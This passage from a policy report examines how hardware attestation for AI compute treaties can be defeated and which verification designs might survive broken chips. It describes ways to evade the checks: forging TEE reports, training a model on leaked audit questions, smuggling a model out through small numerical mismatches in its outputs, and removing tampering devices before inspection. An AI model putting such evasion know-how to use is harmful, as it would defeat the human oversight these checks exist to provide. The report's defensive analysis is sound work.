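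A leak of secrets breaks attestation if one of the secrets is a signing key, as in Foreshadow and TEE.fail. A leak can also invalidate a safety test even if every report remains true. In *Attestable Audits*, the test questions stay secret so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them. A developer who read the questions from the TEE's memory could train the model to answer them correctly and submit it for a new audit. The report that the model had passed the agreed test would be accurate, but the score would no longer measure how the model behaves on questions it has not seen.

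Leaks could stop governments from taking part. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would hold one side's models and the other side's secret tests. Either side might refuse to supply its material if it believed the other could read it.

### A break on day 0, disclosed on day 200 and closed on day 320

Suppose a treaty requires every server in a data centre to send a daily attestation report. On day 0, it first becomes possible to make the host processor produce a false report. Researchers disclose the method on day 200. On day 320, the verifier starts rejecting machines without the fix.

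Over the 365 days that start on day 0, one server sends 200 reports before the disclosure, 120 between disclosure and closure, and 45 afterwards. The verifier accepted all of them when they arrived. To decide what they are worth now, it has to ask how likely a cheating owner was to produce a report that passed. If an honest owner always passes, the chance that an owner who passed was cheating is

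chance of cheating = c × f / (c × f + 1 − c)

where c is the verifier's suspicion before seeing the report and f is the chance that a cheating owner can pass the check. Say the verifier starts with a suspicion of 10%. While it believes that only one cheating owner in a hundred could pass, a good report lowers its suspicion to about 0.1%. If half could pass, the suspicion falls only to about 5%. If every cheating owner could pass, it stays at 10% and the report has told the verifier nothing.

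The disclosure on day 200 changes f even for reports that the verifier accepted months earlier. An owner with full access could probably have used the method from the start, so the first 200 reports lose most of their value at once. Having many reports doesn't help, because an owner who could falsify one could have falsified them all.

The effect on the other reports depends on what the attack exposed. The table compares a firmware flaw like Mior, which an update can fix, with an attack like the voltage glitch, which exposes the secret fused into the processor.

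| When the verifier received the report | Firmware flaw | Fused secret exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Still evidence | Still evidence |
| Days 0 to 199 | No longer evidence | No longer evidence |
| Days 200 to 319, old firmware | Not evidence | Not evidence |
| Days 200 to 319, fixed firmware | Evidence | Not evidence |
| From day 320 | Evidence | Not evidence if the owner could have extracted the secret |

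With the firmware flaw, a verifier can trust a server from the day it first reports the fixed version, so an honest owner who updates on day 210 recovers 110 days of evidence. But an owner who extracted the exposed secret on day 50 can still use it on day 400 to sign a report that lists the newest firmware.

The top row depends on who kept the reports. A valid signature doesn't show when the hardware made it. An owner could keep one server on the old firmware and make a false report in 2027 that contains a random number from 2025. The verifier therefore needs its own record of when each report arrived. This matters for Shavit's design, in which some chips might store their logs locally until an inspector reads them, and for anyone who saves a signed answer from *Attestable Audits* to show a court years later.

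Day 0 would also be less clear in practice than in the example, as the calculation for Mior showed. If the flaw is in the processor's design, the break was possible from the day the owner received the machine, and the top row is empty.

### Why a patch doesn't restore the record

After day 320, the verifier can check some facts again. A patched server can send a new report about the model it is running, and a GPU can respond to another location signal. An auditor can repeat a safety test if the developer still has the model, but a good score shows only that this model passes, not that the server was running it on day 100.

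The size of an old training run is harder to check because the computation is over. Suppose a run starts on day 150 and ends on day 350. By the end, the servers have the new firmware and can reliably certify that the final model came from the version saved on day 320. The history of that earlier version still depends on certificates from the exposed period, so 170 of the run's 200 days have no reliable evidence.

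The owner could hand over the training record so that an inspector could rerun parts of it. This would support the claim that the declared run took place, but it would not rule out other training on the same machines. The verifier had relied on reports from every server to do that.

This loss also hurts honest owners. A company that followed every rule between day 0 and day 319 has the same reports as one that cheated, so it can't use them to clear itself. The operator of a self-driving car would have a similar problem if an accident happened on day 150 and the trial began on day 400. The other side could point out that the operator had physical access to the hardware, and the court would need other evidence of which model was driving.

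Gloria Z advises treating machines with outdated firmware as insecure as soon as someone discovers and patches a flaw. For future reports, this would end the exposure sooner than Intel's grace period of up to twelve months. Even if the verifier in the example had stopped the exposure on the day of disclosure, it still could not have trusted the reports from the first 200 days.

### Do cost, scale and the risk of discovery still deter cheating?

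An owner who could falsify a report might still choose not to. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", who would like to break the rules but only if nobody finds out. To falsify reports, such an owner has to buy equipment, involve staff and risk discovery for as long as the run lasts. Shavit thought remote reports from the chips might deter most owners, even though a determined one could defeat them.

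The equipment costs too little to deter anyone who can afford the GPUs. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, whose owner secretly uses 1% of the capacity. Those 100 GPUs together perform 10^17 operations per second, so they would reach 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets its strict threshold at 10^24 operations. Shavit estimates that training Chinchilla, a large language model from 2022, took a little over half that many operations.

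In Gloria Z's example, the owner doesn't need a broken TEE, because the hypervisor can start a second VM without the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier required approved software on every GPU, the owner would need false reports from the 13 servers that hold the 100 GPUs. Assuming one per server, DDRop interposers would cost about $2,100 in total at the researchers' production price, excluding design and assembly. The GPUs would cost about $3 million at the price Baker and colleagues use.

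The run would also fit easily into the exposure window, which in the example lasts 320 days, long enough for two such runs. An owner who learned of the flaw only from the public disclosure on day 200 could start that day and finish on day 316, four days before the verifier closed the window.

Scale is a better argument for deterrence. To cheat with DDRop on a run that uses thousands of GPUs, somebody has to install an interposer in each of many servers. More staff then know about the cheating, and random inspections have more chances to find a modified machine. Harack and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails if one altered device is enough to defeat the whole system. TEE.fail comes close to that if the verifier doesn't track which key belongs to which server, because an attacker could then use one extracted key to forge attestations for the entire data centre.

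Shavit expected most hardware attacks to damage the chip in ways that an inspector would notice. The recent interposers weaken that expectation because they need not mark the processor, and an owner who has extracted a key can remove the interposer before an inspection. An inspector who examines only the AI chips would be looking in the wrong place. Mior and Fabricked leave even less to find, because the owner can restore the original BIOS.

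The owner also chooses how to cheat. Baker and colleagues note that a rational owner will attack the weakest part of the system, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. If a treaty has a 90% chance of catching hidden data centres but only a 10% chance of catching false reports from declared ones, an owner who knows this will file false reports and have about a 10% chance of being caught. Attestation that works well against other methods of cheating does little to raise that chance.

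Deterrence could plausibly still work on a company under domestic law. The company may gain a few months over its competitors by cheating, but its managers risk prosecution, and any technician who helped could report them. A government may value the gain much more and can protect or threaten the staff involved. If it is willing to let the treaty collapse, getting caught may leave it not much worse off than it would be without a treaty.

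An owner who relies on a firmware flaw also risks having researchers disclose it partway through a run and the verifier demand updated firmware within days. The owner would then have to stop, find another method or explain why some servers had not been updated. This risk is much greater if the verifier can shorten the update deadline from 120 days to 10. An owner who uses TEE.fail does not face it, because there is no patch for TEE.fail.

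## Verification designs meant to survive a broken chip

No patch will stop an owner from using TEE.fail, but a new generation of processors could. Another remedy is to seal the hardware so that nobody can tamper with it unnoticed, and a third is to collect evidence about AI workloads that does not depend on a chip's signature. Most of the hardware remedies are years away from use in AI servers. Checks that don't rely on a trusted chip could start sooner, but only in a closely guarded building.

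### Memory that detects old data

A processor needs counters and an integrity tree to detect when memory returns old data. Intel dropped both from its server chips so that they could protect more memory. Each piece of data also needs a check value. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for lower-overhead memory protection, gives an example with 8 bytes of check values for every 64 bytes of data. At that rate, a terabyte of data needs 128 gigabytes of check values, plus space for the counters.

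A terabyte of memory requires a twelve-level tree, so one read could trigger about a dozen more in the worst case. Processors keep recently used counters in their cache, so the average would be much lower, but the tree still uses memory bandwidth and slows access.

Freshness checks would have stopped the replays in BadRAM and Battering RAM, as well as both DDRop attacks, including the one that produces a false measurement even in TDX's stronger integrity mode. WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic, so stopping them requires encryption that varies with every write. *SecDDR* reduces the overhead of integrity protection but leaves the encryption unchanged, so it would not protect a server with deterministic encryption against TEE.fail.

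Memory freshness checks would probably not have stopped Fabricked or Mior. In those attacks, the Secure Processor's writes are misrouted inside the chip before they reach the circuit that encrypts main memory. The freshness counters would therefore not change, and the old ownership table would still be accepted as current.

AMD already has this kind of protection on its Versal Premium Gen 2, which can encrypt memory with rolling counters that block replay, according to ServeTheHome's report from the Hot Chips 2026 conference. Versal chips combine processor cores with programmable logic and are a separate line from the EPYC processors that host confidential VMs.

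### Tying a GPU's report to one VM and one machine

In TEE.fail, the attackers were able to use a report from a GPU in another computer because the report didn't identify the VM that the GPU was serving. NVIDIA could include in the report a hash of the key exchange between the GPU and its driver. The VM would put the same hash in the processor's report, and the verifier would compare the two. This might need only new firmware and software, and it would let the verifier reject a report from another computer's GPU as long as the processor's attestation was sound.

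It would not have stopped TEE.fail. An attacker who can sign the processor's report can copy the borrowed GPU's hash into it.

A verifier could instead record which GPU is in which server when the owner installs them. A GPU rented from elsewhere would then fail the check. Making the record requires a visit, and someone has to update it after every repair. An owner could still use DDRop or Mior to attach the right GPU to a VM with a false measurement.

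Measuring response times could show that two parts are physically close. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya compares a read from a server's own memory, which takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, with a fetch from another server, which takes 1,000 to 2,000. A measuring device beside the server should be able to distinguish the two, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration between neighbouring servers. An earlier design, SAGE, times the GPU from an SGX enclave on the same host, so an attacker who breaks the enclave could falsify the timing.

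### Sealed enclosures and a second processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the evidence away from the host processor. Its design, flexHEG, puts an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions pass through this processor, whose design anyone can audit. It can sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a given amount of computation" without revealing the exact amount or the model. It can optionally enforce rules too, for example by refusing to run the chip until someone installs a required update. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

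An owner would gain little from a false TDX or SEV-SNP report under this design, because the verifier would rely on the guarantee processor's signature. The customer's secrets would be less safe if the enclosure surrounded only the GPU, because an attacker could still fit an interposer to the host's memory modules. Keeping out the TEE.fail and DDRop boards requires an enclosure around the whole server.

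Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe several ways to build the enclosure:

- A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. Seals and cameras may be enough for verification, because an owner would struggle to open many enclosures without leaving signs.
- A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.
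- A physically unclonable function derives the signing key from the enclosure's own electrical properties, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. It needs no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, and an attacker might be able to read the key while the chip is using it.

AI chips are harder to cool than the small security modules that have used such enclosures for decades. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to cross the boundary without giving an attacker a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that nobody has tested anti-tamper techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but someone might have to open it to repair a single failed GPU.

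Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would normally pay an extra 1 to 2%, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support, but they do not estimate the actual price. Building the mechanism into new chips would take 1 to 4 years of design work, and older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. Fitting devices to existing chips would be faster. The quickest option is to run the checks as software in the host processor's TEE, but this would be open to the attacks that flexHEG is meant to survive.

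As of April 2025, four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the US security standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They could not estimate how much it would cost to break into each device. That cost matters because an owner who can afford to break into one enclosure may give up if they have to break into thousands.

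On 12 November 2026, AMD announced built-in protection against physical tampering, but not for its server processors or GPUs. Only three chips have it: the 2VE3358TR, 2VE3558TR and 2VE3858TR, according to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026). AMD expects the first samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. A second piece of silicon with sensors covers the back of the main one, and the chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this cover. The design addresses attacks in which someone with laboratory equipment probes a bare chip from behind, like those described in AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*.

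The cover would not have stopped any of the memory interposers, because they never touch the processor. The new chips' glitch detectors come closer to addressing the 2021 attack in which researchers used a voltage glitch to extract an EPYC processor's secrets. They also detect glitches on two power lines at once, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

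### Opening servers at random

Inspectors can look for an interposer without relying on any signature. If they choose servers at random, the chance that they find at least one altered server is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p × q)ⁿ

where p is the share of servers that the owner has altered, q is the chance that an inspection recognises an alteration, and n is the number of inspections. If 1% of servers are altered and inspectors never miss an alteration, 300 inspections give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The result depends heavily on q:

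| Chance of recognising an alteration | Detection after 300 inspections | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so inspections take up a smaller share of a larger site's computing time. If each inspection takes a server with eight GPUs out of service for two hours, 300 inspections use 4,800 GPU-hours, or about half an hour of computing for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs.

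In Gloria Z's example of a secret training run, the owner would have to falsify reports from 13 of 1,250 servers. If each of the 13 contained a DDRop interposer, opening 300 of the 1,250 servers would give about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If the owner had altered only one server, the chance would be 24%.

An inspector who takes out the memory modules should notice a DDRop board. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that an attacker could also swap in modified modules during transit, which would be harder to spot. To guard against this, inspectors might have to take some modules to a laboratory or replace them with their own. Inspectors also have to arrive unannounced, because the board takes only minutes to install and probably no longer to remove. Inspection is a poor defence against TEE.fail and Fabricked, which need not leave anything in the server.

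### Recording what enters and leaves

A training run is of little use outside the data centre if its owner cannot get the model out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore propose a device that monitors every connection between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The device overwrites parts of each packet's header in which the owner could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
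2. It hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a guarded facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

The owner and the verifier do not have to trust each other's chips. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier. The owner recalculates the hashes to confirm that the device is sending nothing else. To produce the random values in the headers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two numbers.

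Attacks on the host's TEE do not affect this record, because the servers do not produce it. But the device cannot stop a forbidden run inside the data centre, and an owner might still smuggle out the result. When a verifier reruns a language model, small numerical differences can change its output, so the check must tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

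This is a worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the owner controls every output. Software that gives exactly the same result on every run would remove most of the problem, and some systems already do this under fixed conditions. Faked hardware failures leak much less, about 1,000 bits a day.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The design assumes that the building has no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio or signals on its power line.

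### Recomputing a sample

The guarded facility needs computers that both sides can accept. Cankaya's working paper suggests at least three small clusters inside the owner's data centre: one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They have no outside connection except the controlled links for challenges and results. All the clusters receive the same records and rerun the declared workload, and they release a result only if their conclusions match.

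Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complicated to check thoroughly. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster in two. A small, simple controller holds the answer the owner claims the model gave. The AI chip gets the model and the input but never sees the claimed answer, so even a compromised chip cannot copy it. The controller compares the chip's result with the claim.

This check would expose an owner who used Mior or TEE.fail to report a permitted model while running another, because when the clusters rerun a recorded prompt on the permitted model, their answer should differ from the recorded one. The check would also expose an invented score on a safety test if the verifier could have the test rerun.

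Verifiers can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. According to Cankaya and colleagues, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much work the data centre does. If only 0.01% are false, the same chance takes 32,000 checks. Cankaya's target is for the whole system, including the network devices, to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

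Rerunning declared work does not rule out hidden work on the same GPUs. To check for it, the verifier could fill a machine's memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen parts of it back within a time limit. A machine that has to hold all this data has no room left for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that clearing the working memory of a few hundred accelerators would take tens of minutes, and clearing their solid-state drives would take hours. The method is still experimental.

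A mismatch can also come from a software bug or a stray bit flip. An owner caught cheating will probably blame one of these, and a verifier who treats every mismatch as cheating will wreck the agreement. Both sides therefore need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

### Proofs that need no trusted computer

A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a computation gave a particular result without revealing the model or the data. Anyone can check the proof on their own computer. Forging a proof would require breaking the underlying mathematics, so a stolen attestation key would not help a forger.

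The obstacle is that such methods are, in the words of Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, "egregiously expensive" for AI. Both co-wrote the flexHEG proposal and favour a hardware solution, but Cankaya, who doesn't favour one, also treats proofs as a fallback for when the technology matures.

Sampling would help here too. If a proof took 10,000 times as much computing as the workload itself (an invented figure), proving every workload would be impossible, but proving one in a million would add only 1% to the data centre's computing. The verifier would then have to wait for 3.2 billion workloads to get 3,200 samples. A busy chatbot service might run that many, but a training run consists of far fewer, much larger steps.

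A proof also doesn't show which machine did the work or what else that machine ran, so the verifier would still need an independent record, such as the network hashes, to choose which workloads the owner must prove.

### Layers that fail together

Combining these checks makes cheating riskier because each covers gaps in the others. An inspector can find a DDRop board that attestation misses, and recomputation can expose a false report signed with a key that left no trace. Cankaya argues that an owner who wants to stay hidden has to defeat every check on every attempt, because the verifier needs to catch only one mistake.

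The benefit of layering checks depends on whether they fail independently. If three checks each miss half of all violations, one violation in eight gets past all three when their failures are unrelated, but half get past when a single flaw causes all the failures. Cankaya also concedes that an owner can secretly rehearse attacks on a copy of the system and use only those that work reliably.

| Check | What it depends on |
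|---|---|
| GPU attestation and signed location replies | NVIDIA's root key and the secrecy of each GPU's key |
| flexHEG | The enclosure and the guarantee processor, which may have the same flaw on every chip |
| Random inspection | Unannounced access and inspectors who recognise an alteration |
| Network records and recomputation | A building with no hidden way to communicate |
| Cryptographic proofs | The mathematics and an independent record of the workloads |

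Checks that seem independent can rely on the same root key. A verifier might use NVIDIA's attestation to confirm a GPU's firmware, its location and the encryption of its links, and count these as three layers. Someone who obtained NVIDIA's root key could certify false device keys and defeat all three. Buying host processors from both Intel and AMD would not help, because the GPU checks would still depend on NVIDIA's key.

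Cankaya requires the recomputing clusters to have separate supply chains and to share as little code and design as possible. Even this has limits, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect with an electron microscope. Two suppliers that use the same factory might therefore share a weakness that neither knows about.

Most of the checks that do not rely on the owner's chips are still vulnerable if the building's physical security fails. A hidden cable could carry a model around the network device, and the run that produced it would not be checked by recomputation. A guard bribed to overlook the cable could also warn the owner before an inspection. Cankaya regards physical monitoring as necessary for the foreseeable future and suggests cameras, sensors and guards from different backgrounds, since one side would find it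 harder to corrupt them all.
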